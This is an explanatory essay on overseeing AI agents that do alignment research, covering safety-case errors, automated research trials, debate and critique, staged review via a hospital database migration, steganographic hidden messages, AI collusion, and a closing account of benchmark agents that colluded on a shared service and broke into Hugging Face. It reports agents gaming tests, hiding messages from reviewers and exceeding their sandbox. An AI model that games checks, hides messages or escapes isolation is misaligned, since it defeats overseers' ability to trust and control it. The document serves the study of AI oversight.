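None of this requires a hidden aim. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute extended that point to plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Each generation of agents would also help show that the next is safe. The researchers argue that even if the agents aren't scheming, developers could end up with a convincing but badly wrong case for safety.

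The argument starts from a distinction between crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree what is correct, and fuzzy ones. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, physicists long accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory.

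In safety research, one such task is deciding what an indirect measurement shows. Developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so they rely on honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and similar stand-ins, and somebody has to judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers may miss an AI agent's mistakes here more often than a human colleague's:

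- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might call a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model under test.
- Agents can write far more papers than people can read with care.
- Later work may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

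Another such task is combining the results, which can go wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new system is trustworthy rather than scheming. A developer who started from even odds and treated the papers as independent would reach odds of $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, which is about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But suppose all ten papers share one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, the papers are worthless and the odds are still even, so the overall chance of scheming is about $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.001$, or 5%. That is roughly fifty times the first estimate, and reviewers would not find the error by checking each paper separately, because it comes from treating the papers as independent.

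A mistaken safety case could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake, whereas in most sciences later experiments would expose such an error.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have judged fairly well, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the same problem in other fields. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many of today's errors are easy to catch. They have not measured how many go undetected, so their claim that agents' errors will be harder to find than people's is still a prediction. The point about combining evidence seems stronger, because it holds even if reviewers judge every paper correctly.

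### Two trials of automated research

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave research to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. One used benchmarks to grade the agents' work, and the other used human graders.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August, had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

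$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

For instance, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not score well by exploiting a single test. The agents could not see another benchmark.

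The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. It also beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which they had proposed one. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. They also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because agents had re-ran the same model to get a higher score by chance.

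The grading was supposed to fail any method that damaged the model's general abilities, but with a few hundred questions per test, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Every winning method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a far less defined job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, allowed six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked an agent to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

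The agents had handled the engineering without help. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and started from ideas much like those of Kirgis and colleagues. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, a co-author, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so they had shown bad judgement, not reward hacking.

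| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known failure in a small model | Answer the main question of an unpublished paper |
| Grader | Benchmarks, one of them hidden | The paper's own authors |
| Feedback during the work | A score after every attempt | Reviews by AI tools |
| Result | Improvement on all ten failures | Two rejections |
| Main doubt about the grading | Benchmarks only stand in for behaviour in real use | Two papers, and graders who knew that an AI had written them |

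The contrast fits the view that agents do well where a reliable score can guide them, but doesn't prove it, because the open-ended questions were probably harder as well as less measurable. A second trial of one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one model.

### AI help for the reviewer

If people can't judge the work unaided, they can use other AI systems to help, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. The simplest form is critique, in which a model looks for faults and a person decides whether they matter.

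The agents in the Kirgis study had such critics, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the research. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. These results suggest that such critics are better at finding faults than at ranking them. Because both papers were bad, the copy's rejections don't show that it could recognize a good one.

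In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The hope is that a false conclusion must rest on at least one false step, which the opponent can point out, so that the judge needs to check only that step. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, two models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judges could not read the story. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. But the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, and no text settles a dispute about what a safety experiment implies. Bowkis and colleagues add that a safety assessment may be wrong without containing a false step, as with the ten papers, because the mistake lies in how the pieces combine.

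Decomposition splits the judgement into smaller questions, has people or models answer them, and combines the answers. Splitting up the work itself, so that reviewers see it before it is finished, is a different remedy. Decomposition helps if each small question is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. For example, "How relevant is this experiment to that system?" is a smaller question than "Is the system safe?", but answering it still takes judgement. Small errors also add up. If a verdict depends on 20 answers and each is independently right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only 36% of the time.

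Carlsmith doubts that either method would let laypeople judge very difficult work. He imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, evaluating a new piece of string theory. He thinks they would be poorly placed to judge it even if they could divide it into many small questions and listen to AI systems debate it. Human string theorists might be in the same position if an AI system produced string theory beyond their level.

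This intuition is about an extreme case, and Carlsmith doesn't draw a general conclusion from it. Overseers who want AI systems to do research as well as the best human experts face a much smaller gap than the laypeople in his example, and he thinks scalable oversight is substantially easier there. To find out how wide a gap these methods can bridge, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help on questions that are hard for them but easy for a specialist, then comparing their verdicts with the specialist's.

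## How can opaque work be divided into stages that people can review?

In most of the cases so far, reviewers saw the work only when it was finished. Staged review brings them in earlier. The overseer divides a job into stages that each end in a product people can inspect, and puts a gate between stages. At each gate, a person or a program approves the product, returns it for more work or stops the job. Staged review does not require the models to be any less opaque.

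Suppose a hospital wants AI agents to move its patient records from a twenty-year-old database to a new one. It could give a single agent full access and wait a week for it to report success. But in the old database, a blank allergy field means that nobody asked the patient, while the new one displays a blank as "no known allergies". If the agent copies blanks as blanks, the number of records may match exactly, yet a doctor may give penicillin to someone who is allergic to it. A pharmacist who read a list of the fields and their meanings before the copying began might well catch this, whereas someone testing the finished database would have to think to check what the blank allergy fields originally meant.

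### Controls at the edges of a component

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people can understand and control a system made of opaque parts without understanding the parts. He expected deep learning to stay opaque and thought it unwise to plan on anything else. But a team can decide what a component receives, what it may use and where its output goes. Drexler offered several such controls as options to try, but did not claim that any of them would be enough. He wrote before general-purpose language models came into wide use, which changes how well each control works.

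The simplest control is to limit information. A component can't use or pass on a fact it never had, however it encodes its messages to other components. If nothing that feeds the hospital's report writer has received a patient's name, no name can appear in the report. Components can infer some facts they weren't given, but not all. In Drexler's example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

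Withholding information works only if the model didn't learn it in training, though, and the hospital controls only what the model sees in use. It can't make a general-purpose model forget how databases work or what a back door is. It can withhold facts that never reached the training data, such as the password to the live database or the list of charts that a nurse will check next week. This is still worth doing, because an agent would need such facts to do serious damage or to prepare for the check. Removing names may not be enough to hide a patient's identity, because a date of birth, a village and a rare diagnosis may together reveal it. Withholding the password fails if the agent can open a folder where someone has left it.

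Outside tools can make a component's work visible. Drexler expects that if developers train a system with access to an efficient tool, and put enough pressure on its size and running costs, it won't develop the same ability itself. It would then have to call the tool whenever it needed that ability, and an overseer could log each call. The hospital might, for example, supply a service that translates old drug codes into new ones.

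Developers of today's models usually work in the opposite order, training the model on an enormous body of text before giving it tools. The model may therefore reproduce the drug codes from memory and skip the lookup, much as GPT-5.2 reproduced memorized details in the programming benchmark. A log without lookups then doesn't prove that the model translated no codes. The hospital can solve this with permissions that make the new database accept a drug code only with the number of a logged lookup. The log is then complete, even if the model could have produced the codes without the service.

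The pattern of calls may also reveal what a job is about, which Drexler describes as a kind of "mind reading". A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning. In the hospital, a migration routinely involves reading the pharmacy table but not opening a connection to an outside server.

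This works best when each service is narrow. But many agents now have a command line, a single service that lets them do almost anything, and much of their other work happens inside one model without calling any service. Some good and bad purposes also produce the same pattern of calls. For example, migrating a database and stealing it both involve reading every record. They differ in where the data goes, so the hospital should concentrate on the calls that send data out.

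Finally, developers can separate learning from use. People learn from a job while they do it, but a developer can train a model, freeze its weights and then put it to work. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls this "train, then deploy". Current practice mostly fits this pattern, since commercial models normally keep the same weights while customers use them. But agents also save notes and reread earlier conversations, which can carry an error or a planted instruction from one task to the next without any change to the weights. The hospital can start every stage with a fresh copy of the model and give it only the approved products of earlier stages, so that reviewers have read everything that passes from one stage to the next. Frozen weights don't guarantee steady behaviour, however. The file agent that deletes things only when a disk fills up does so without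 any change to its weights.

### Are abilities far from the task absent?

Drexler also made a stronger claim, that abilities far from a system's task, such as vehicle guidance in a translation system, would be "reliably absent". He argued that model size, training time and computing all cost money, so a developer who optimises hard for one task will leave out abilities the task doesn't need, much as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. On this view, stronger optimisation makes a component safer. The hospital would have no reason to fear that a program for matching database fields might break into its network, because the program would lack the ability.

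This has turned out to be wrong for general-purpose models. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, a single model did both the engineering and the writing. Researchers trying to forecast rare failures could look for dangerous chemical and biological instructions in ordinary assistants because those models contained the knowledge. A hospital that uses such a model to match fields also gets all of its other abilities.

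The cost argument seems to go wrong in assuming, as Drexler did, that developers would optimise each component for its own task. In practice, a few developers optimise one model for many tasks and spread the cost over all their customers, so each customer pays very little for the abilities they don't need. Breadth can also improve narrow work, and Drexler accepts in his report that wide knowledge of the world improves translation.

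A weaker version of the claim is still true. Drexler's list of controls includes training specialist models on a narrow set of examples and compressing a large model into a smaller one that holds less information. A small network trained only to standardise dates of birth can't write malware. But specialist models take effort to build and may do worse on unusual cases.

A better option for the migration is to keep the model away from the live records. The model writes a conversion script, people and tests check it, and ordinary software runs it. Once approved, the script can do only what is in its code. This also avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness, because the script runs the same way in a rehearsal as in the real migration unless it contains a condition that distinguishes the two, and a programmer can read the script to look for one. This approach is possible only for work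 that someone can write as a program. A hospital that wanted an AI system to answer patients' questions would have to let the model itself answer them.

### The open agency

In 2023 Drexler proposed a fuller design, the open agency, which divides authority without limiting the models' abilities, so any role can go to a large and highly capable model. It copies the way people already run big projects. In the version described in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, several models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks, each with a set authority and budget, and an assessment of the results leads to changes in the plans or even the goals. This suits slow projects with many parts, such as building a factory, better than tasks that need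 split-second decisions, such as driving a car.

The hospital could organise its migration as follows:

| Stage | Product handed over | What the reviewer checks | What the component is not told | What stops or reverses the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of all tables and fields, with their meanings | Database staff compare the list with their own documents and ask the wards about unclear fields | Patients' names, and any password that allows changes | Staff discard the list; no record has changed |
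| Planning | Three competing plans, each with a field-by-field mapping, a way back and the critics' objections | A doctor and a pharmacist read the mappings, and a manager picks a plan or returns all three | Planners: the rival plans. Critics: which model wrote each plan | Without an approved plan, nobody writes a script |
| Scripting | A conversion script | A programmer reads the script and runs it on test records that the staff made up | The test records | The script can run only in a closed test environment |
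| Rehearsal | A converted copy of the database and a list of mismatches | A program compares totals, and nurses compare a random sample of old and new charts | Which charts the nurses will draw | Staff delete the copy |
| Live move | One ward's records at a time, with a log | Ward staff confirm that their charts are right before the next ward starts | Passwords for the other wards | The ward returns to the old database, which staff have kept up to date |
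| Assessment | A report on errors in the first three months | Doctors compare the report with the hospital's incident records | Which models wrote the plan and the script | The old database stays until the hospital's board agrees to delete it |

Reviewers have several chances to catch the allergy problem. Database staff may spot it in the inventory. If they don't, the pharmacist can see in the mapping that blanks are copied as blanks, and ask what a blank means. If the pharmacist misses it too, a nurse may notice in the rehearsal that the new record lists no known allergies for a patient whom nobody ever asked. By then the hospital has lost some time, but it hasn't yet used the new records to treat anyone.

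The mapping is also better to review than a chain of thought because it determines what happens next, whereas a model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer. The script writer has to work from the mapping, and the programmer checks the script against it. A planner could still have had a bad reason for a line in the mapping, but the hospital approves the line itself.

Picking a plan gives the hospital only limited control over what the plan contains. Choosing among three plans conveys at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information about what the hospital wants, and choosing among a million would convey only about 20, while a plan may run to thousands of words. Most of the reviewers' influence therefore comes from the written objections they give when they send a plan back.

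Drexler expects bounded tasks to remove much of the danger, because a system that only has to finish an assignment on time and within budget gains nothing from open-ended power. But a limit on the task doesn't make the work honest. The impossible programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat were also bounded. Drexler accepts that reward hacking and deception remain risks, and regards them as engineering and governance problems that don't follow from capability itself. A company could also set a budget and a deadline for a single agent doing the whole job, but the open agency adds products and exchanges that outsiders can read, and reviewers who had no part in making them.

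How much those reviewers help depends on how independent they are. Drexler thinks that competitors, critics and monitors with opposing roles can produce trustworthy results even if none of them is trustworthy on its own, but critics that share the planners' training may share their blind spots or collude with them.

### Approving a step before the result is known

Ought, a machine learning lab that developed the research assistant Elicit, published a broader argument for this kind of structure in 2022. It placed AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning directly. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole and supervise it only by its final results.

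One of Ought's examples is a system that advises a business on product launches and hiring. An outcome-based version would learn from the profits that followed earlier decisions. A process-based version would learn to take the actions a human supervisor approves in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with AI tools. A version in between might let the supervisor narrow the options, then use a forecast of long-term results to choose among those that look equally good. Ought also puts Drexler's 2019 proposal in between, because each service has a clearly defined role but its developers train it on outcomes. The hospital's migration belongs there too if it uses commercial models in the roles.

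People already trust much work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, even though they had never launched one like it. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in this way on tasks where results come too late to learn from, such as forecasts over several decades. The hospital is in a similar position because it will migrate its records only once, and if it relied on outcomes to reveal a bad allergy mapping, it would find out when a patient was injured.

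Ought's other reason was that a capable enough system will exploit any measure of outcomes. Suppose the hospital rewarded its agents for a low number of complaints in the first month. An agent could keep complaints down by filling in missing entries with plausible values to make the charts look complete. A pharmacist who judges each line of the mapping would not reward this. But experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that models can learn to exploit approval too. Judging steps helps only as far as people can tell a good step from a bad one. That is easier for a line of a mapping than for a finished database, but some jobs may not split so neatly.

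*Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and says it is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards only the current step, but the person who approves that step considers where it will lead.

Ought worried that such systems wouldn't last. A developer can almost always improve a chosen measure by training all the components together on it, but this gradually destroys their separate meanings. If a vendor tuned the hospital's planner and script writer together on the number of completed migrations, the mapping could stop meaning what the pharmacist thinks it means, even though the script writer still produces a working script from it.

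Ought hoped that a process-based system might resist this by having an evaluator reject any change that blurred a component's role. One reader replied that the people in charge would have no obvious reason to keep such a rule under pressure for better results. He thought modular systems were more likely to win because developers can easily reuse their parts. Another reader answered that the same people would worry about how a system tuned only on outcomes would behave in unfamiliar situations. Ought conceded that systems are much more likely to drift towards tuning on outcomes than away from it, as computer vision and language processing already had.

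Much of current models' training rewards final results, though OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports significantly better performance from feedback on each step. The hospital doesn't have to wait for developers to settle this before it uses staged review. It can't change how a vendor trained its models, but it can decide what the models hand over and who has to approve it.

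### Where the gates should go

Every gate takes up somebody's time, and having a pharmacist approve every line of a hospital's code would take too long. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies where checks are most useful. He treats a factory line and a chain of AI reasoning as the same problem, in which an item passes through $H$ steps and someone marks it good or bad at the end. He places $k$-step supervision between outcome supervision and process supervision. It gives a verdict after every $k$ steps as well as one on the final result. The overseer can read all the steps under all three kinds of supervision, but the kinds differ in how many steps come with a judgement of whether they were correct.

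The conversion script in the migration is such a chain. It puts each record through a series of operations, such as standardising dates, translating codes and merging duplicates, and in the rehearsal the nurses mark the finished charts as right or wrong. Later operations make it harder for the hospital to tell from these marks alone whether an early operation is faulty, because some repair or hide the damage and others add errors of their own. The marks therefore come out much the same whether the early operation was sound or not.

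Emadi measures the visible difference with the $\chi^2$-divergence. If $P$ gives the probabilities of the possible results when the step is sound, and $Q$ gives them when it is faulty, then

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$$

This is zero if the fault makes no difference to the results. Let $\Delta^2$ be its value immediately after step $t$. Each later step preserves at most a share $\eta$ of the difference. If $\eta$ is 1, the whole difference can survive, and if it is 0, the step produces the same mix of results whatever it receives. There are $H-t$ steps left, so the difference at the end is at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$. To tell a sound step from a faulty one, with the chances of a false alarm and of a miss adding up to no more than $\epsilon$, the overseer needs at least

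$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

marked items.

With invented values of $\eta = 0.5$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the nurses have to mark at least 4,148 charts if the suspect operation lies ten steps before the end. If someone marks the half-converted records at a gate five steps after the operation, 130 may be enough. Each step between the operation and the next check doubles the number.

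Turned round, the formula shows how far back a given number of marks can reach. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon:

$$H_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln\!\big(n\Delta^2/(1-\epsilon)^2\big)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With 1,000 marked charts, the limit is just under 8 steps, so reviewers can't use the marks to reliably judge an operation eight or more steps before the end. If all steps blur the difference equally, it's best to space the gates evenly, because the hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest gap. With $m$ gates in a process of $H$ steps, the longest gap can't be shorter than $H/(m+1)$, rounded up. A script with 24 operations would need three gates, after operations 6, 12 and 18. In a simulation with 20 steps and three gates, Emadi found a worst-case error of 0.41 with even spacing, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 when he placed the gates at random or bunched them near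 the start or the end.

In practice, some steps lose more information than others. Emadi therefore adds up $\ln(1/\eta)$ from step to step and places the next gate as far along as the number of samples allows, which puts gates closer together where the loss is faster. In the migration, information is probably lost fastest when duplicates are merged. After two records for the same patient are merged, a reviewer may be unable to tell which one contained the allergy, so a gate just before the merge is more useful than one just after it.

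Repeating the whole job is a poor substitute for a gate, because rehearsals from the same mistaken mapping would all contain the same mistake. If the correlation between the results of repeated attempts is $\rho$, then $W$ attempts are worth only $W/(1+(W-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. When Emadi had a language model attempt grade-school mathematics problems 16 times each, the correlation was about 0.49 and the 16 attempts were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

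The formulas show when a final result reveals too little, but they don't guarantee that a closer check reveals enough. Emadi's placement rule treats the lower limit on $n$ as if it were also sufficient, although he proves this only for simplified cases. In one of his simulations, a simple test was already no better than guessing at about 23 steps from the end, although the formula put the horizon at 26. A gate must also check for the right thing. Emadi counts imperfect inspections as a further loss of information, and for some faults the loss is total. Comparing row totals gives the same result whether the allergy mapping is right or wrong, so for that fault it is equivalent to having no gate.

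The limit applies to conclusions drawn from good and bad marks alone. A hospital that has kept its logs can trace one bad chart back through every operation and so judge the steps after the fact. This is often quicker than collecting thousands of marks, but someone has to notice the bad chart first.

The hospital chooses a plan only once. With $n = 1$ and the same values as before, the critical horizon is zero, so a single migration that seems to have gone well is very weak evidence that the plan was sound. Reviewers have to judge the plan on its merits, as the telescope's engineers did.

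Emadi's model also leaves out how much harm a fault does before anyone finds it, and whether anyone can undo that harm. Only one step separates the last ward's move from the deletion of the old database, so a rule about spacing would not put a gate between them. But the hospital needs one there, because after the deletion nobody can look up which patients were never asked about their allergies.

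## Can every stage pass review and the whole still go wrong?

Suppose a job passes through three gates, each of which catches 80% of faults when tested alone. If the gates miss faults independently, 0.8% of faults ($0.2^3$) get past all three. A fourth such gate would reduce this to 0.16%.

Now suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to every gate, and that each gate still catches 80% overall. Each gate must then catch 80 out of every 90 visible faults, or about 89%. If $b$ is the share of invisible faults, $r$ the overall catch rate and $m$ the number of gates, the share of faults that gets through is

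$$b + (1-b)\left(1-\frac{r}{1-b}\right)^m$$

With $b = 0.1$, $r = 0.8$ and $m = 3$, this comes to about 10.1%, more than twelve times the previous share. A fourth gate hardly helps, because the share cannot fall below $b$.

Testing the gates separately doesn't reveal the shared blind spot, because each gate catches 80% of faults with or without it. In sequence, if the gates are independent, the second catches 80% of the faults that the first missed. With the shared blind spot, the second catches only 44%, and the third catches 9% of what is left. A manager who sees the third gate finding almost nothing might conclude that the work is nearly free of faults. Planting known faults and counting how many reach the end would correct this impression, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

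### Why AI reviewers make the same mistakes

In the hospital's migration, the database staff, the pharmacist and the nurse had different reasons to notice the blank allergy field. If the hospital replaced them with AI reviewers that had all learned from the same software manuals to read a blank field as "none", every reviewer would approve the mapping. Adding more reviewers with the same training would not help.

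Using different models to review the stages may not prevent shared errors, because developers train models on much of the same public text and tune them by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

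In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Emadi's experiment showed that repeated attempts by one model also overlap.

These measurements come mostly from questions with known answers, so they don't give a value of $b$ for a hospital's gates. They are still a reason not to multiply miss rates as if the reviewers were independent. Using a second reviewer from another company helps somewhat. A different kind of reviewer, such as a script that counts records or a nurse who knows the patient, probably helps more. But people and models can also miss the same errors, especially when the models were trained on human approval.

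### Harmless steps that do harm together

A reviewer at a gate usually examines one product, so they can miss faults that exist only in the combination of several. Suppose the team that moves a ward to the new database switches off the old system's drug alerts because the new system has its own. Another team mutes the new system's alerts for a month because half-loaded records keep setting off false alarms. A reviewer could reasonably approve either decision, but with both in place, a doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient gets no warning.

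The hospital can write down what must be true of the whole system, such as "a doctor who prescribes a drug that the patient is allergic to gets a warning", and test that with an invented patient after every change. Reviewing every combination of steps isn't practical, because a conversion script with 24 operations has 276 pairs of operations and 2,024 groups of three. The test fails if the warning doesn't appear, whichever combination caused the problem. But testing this way protects only the properties that someone listed, so it wouldn't detect missing drug alerts if the hospital forgot to list them.

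An AI component with a harmful aim could exploit the same gap by spreading a plan over many steps that each look harmless. The danger could also arise without such a component if a developer trains all the components together on the final result, because they may come to function as one system whose overall behaviour can't be seen in any single part. This is another reason to train them separately, besides Ought's worry that their roles would blur. Somebody should also read the exchanges from beginning to end, because a reviewer who confirms that each step follows from the last may still not ask where the steps are leading.

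### One component may hold the whole problem

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, objected in 2022 that splitting an AI system into separate services doesn't remove the central difficulty. He expected that either no service would have the general intelligence the job needs, leaving the system too weak to matter, or one would, and the designers would face the entire alignment problem inside that service.

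Soares raised this objection because he expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities start to carry over to many new domains while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. A service that had seemed safe could then quickly become dangerous. Soares presented his objection as a reply to an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

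The first outcome isn't much of a threat to the open agency, which allows a highly capable model in any role. The second is more serious, because in the hospital the planner needs the most intelligence and nobody can show that its aims are harmless. But the pharmacist judges the mapping itself, so the hospital doesn't have to trust the planner's aims.

So the strength of the objection depends on whether reviewers can judge the product. If the planner were designing a new AI system, and no reviewer could tell a sound design from a subtly dangerous one, approving the design would amount to trusting the planner, and splitting up the work would have achieved little. The open agency has the same limit as other review of outputs. Adding roles doesn't remove that limit, although dividing the work well may leave fewer products that nobody can judge.

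Carlsmith raises a similar concern about the safety of the components, and distinguishes a component that misbehaves alone, such as a script writer that plants a back door, from several that coordinate. For the first case, he suggests using components that lack the abilities to form and pursue a hidden plan. If a company were made up entirely of copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, all writing text that people can read, its overseers might have good grounds to think that no component is plotting. This option becomes less useful as jobs demand longer and more independent work, because the planning ability a model needs to finish such a job would also let it pursue another aim.

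### Exchanges that reviewers can't see

Coordination is harder to rule out if components can communicate unnoticed. Carlsmith mentions that they could hide information in ordinary-looking text (steganography) or in a memory that several components share.

A hidden message needs little room. Suppose the planner writes a mapping with 400 lines and can choose between two equally natural wordings on each line. Those choices can carry 400 bits, enough for 50 characters of ordinary text. A pharmacist could check every line and find nothing wrong, while the script writer could read a password or an instruction from the pattern of wordings.

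One defence is to have a separate program paraphrase the text before passing it on, which scrambles the pattern. The hospital could go further and make the planner fill in a form with a fixed list of permitted entries. The planner can then express each decision in only one way, and its remaining choices are the ones the pharmacist checks. Carlsmith also suggests testing whether the written reasoning drives the behaviour by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the behaviour changes as it should.

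None of this stops components from coordinating without exchanging anything. Carlsmith points out that they could reason about how the others are likely to reason. Suppose the planner and its critic are copies of one model. The planner could leave a flaw that it would overlook if it were the critic, and correctly expect the critic to do the same. Paraphrasing wouldn't prevent this, because there is no hidden message to remove. The hospital would need to replace the critic with a different model, a person or a mechanical check.

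### Would competing components collude?

Drexler argued in 2019, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that collusion among AI systems depends on conditions that designers can change. He disputes many researchers' assumption that very capable systems would cooperate against the people overseeing them, making it pointless to use one to check another. He says collusion is easier when few systems have to take part, when it can succeed without every system's cooperation, and when the systems are alike and communicate freely. It's also easier when they make repeated decisions while watching one another and know that the others are in the same position.

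Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and Drexler thinks they often have ordinary reasons to do so. Competing planners produce better plans, and varied critics find more mistakes. A component that works on one problem at a time, without a memory of earlier ones, gives more stable results and cannot reciprocate past cooperation.

A calculation shows why he emphasizes variety so much. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if all ten critics stay silent, and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten stay silent is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If they are ten copies that always decide alike, it is 70%. This is the same calculation as for the gates, except that the critics stay silent deliberately, whereas the gates failed through honest mistakes.

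Critics of Drexler's argument reply that systems much more intelligent than people would notice that they all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to cooperate that the designers hadn't foreseen. They wouldn't need to share a goal, because two systems with unrelated goals might each prefer an even chance of getting their way to the certainty that people will switch them off.

Assigning opposing roles only partly addresses the risk of collusion. A critic whose goal is to find faults has a strong reason to expose the planner, but its developer can't be sure that training gave it that goal. Drexler relies on the imperfect alignment that developers can already achieve, and hopes that the system's structure will make it more effective. Limiting what the components can communicate and know depends less on their goals, because it can leave a critic with no means of making a bargain with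 the planner.

Drexler seems right that collusion isn't inevitable, since his opponents would have to show that it succeeds under every arrangement, and they haven't. But an overseer has to know whether collusion would fail under the arrangement in use. That depends partly on whether the components are really separate.

### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. Each agent was meant to work alone. Some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems.

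The trouble began when some agents received benchmark tasks that were unintentionally impossible and started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied them all with software packages. According to Wijk and colleagues, nobody had designed this service to keep its users apart. One agent used it to set up a message board. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

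The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. They had found a way to produce the correct answers, but expected that an automated judge would also read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents also divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments to gather information for the group, even though doing so might make them fail their own tasks.

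| What makes collusion easier, in Drexler's account | What happened among OpenAI's agents | What the hospital can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | About 1,200 took part, so large numbers didn't prevent it | Require several reviewers to approve each product |
| It can succeed without everyone | Agents that stayed out couldn't stop the others | Let a single objection send a plan back |
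| The systems are alike | Many had impossible tasks and the same wish for a passing score | Use different models, with people and scripts among the reviewers |
| They communicate freely | A shared service carried their messages | Give each stage its own services, and pass on only approved products |
| They decide repeatedly and see what others do | They posted results and built on them for days | Start each review with a fresh copy of the model |
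| They know that the others are in the same position | Newcomers could read what others had tried | Withhold the other components' tasks and identities |

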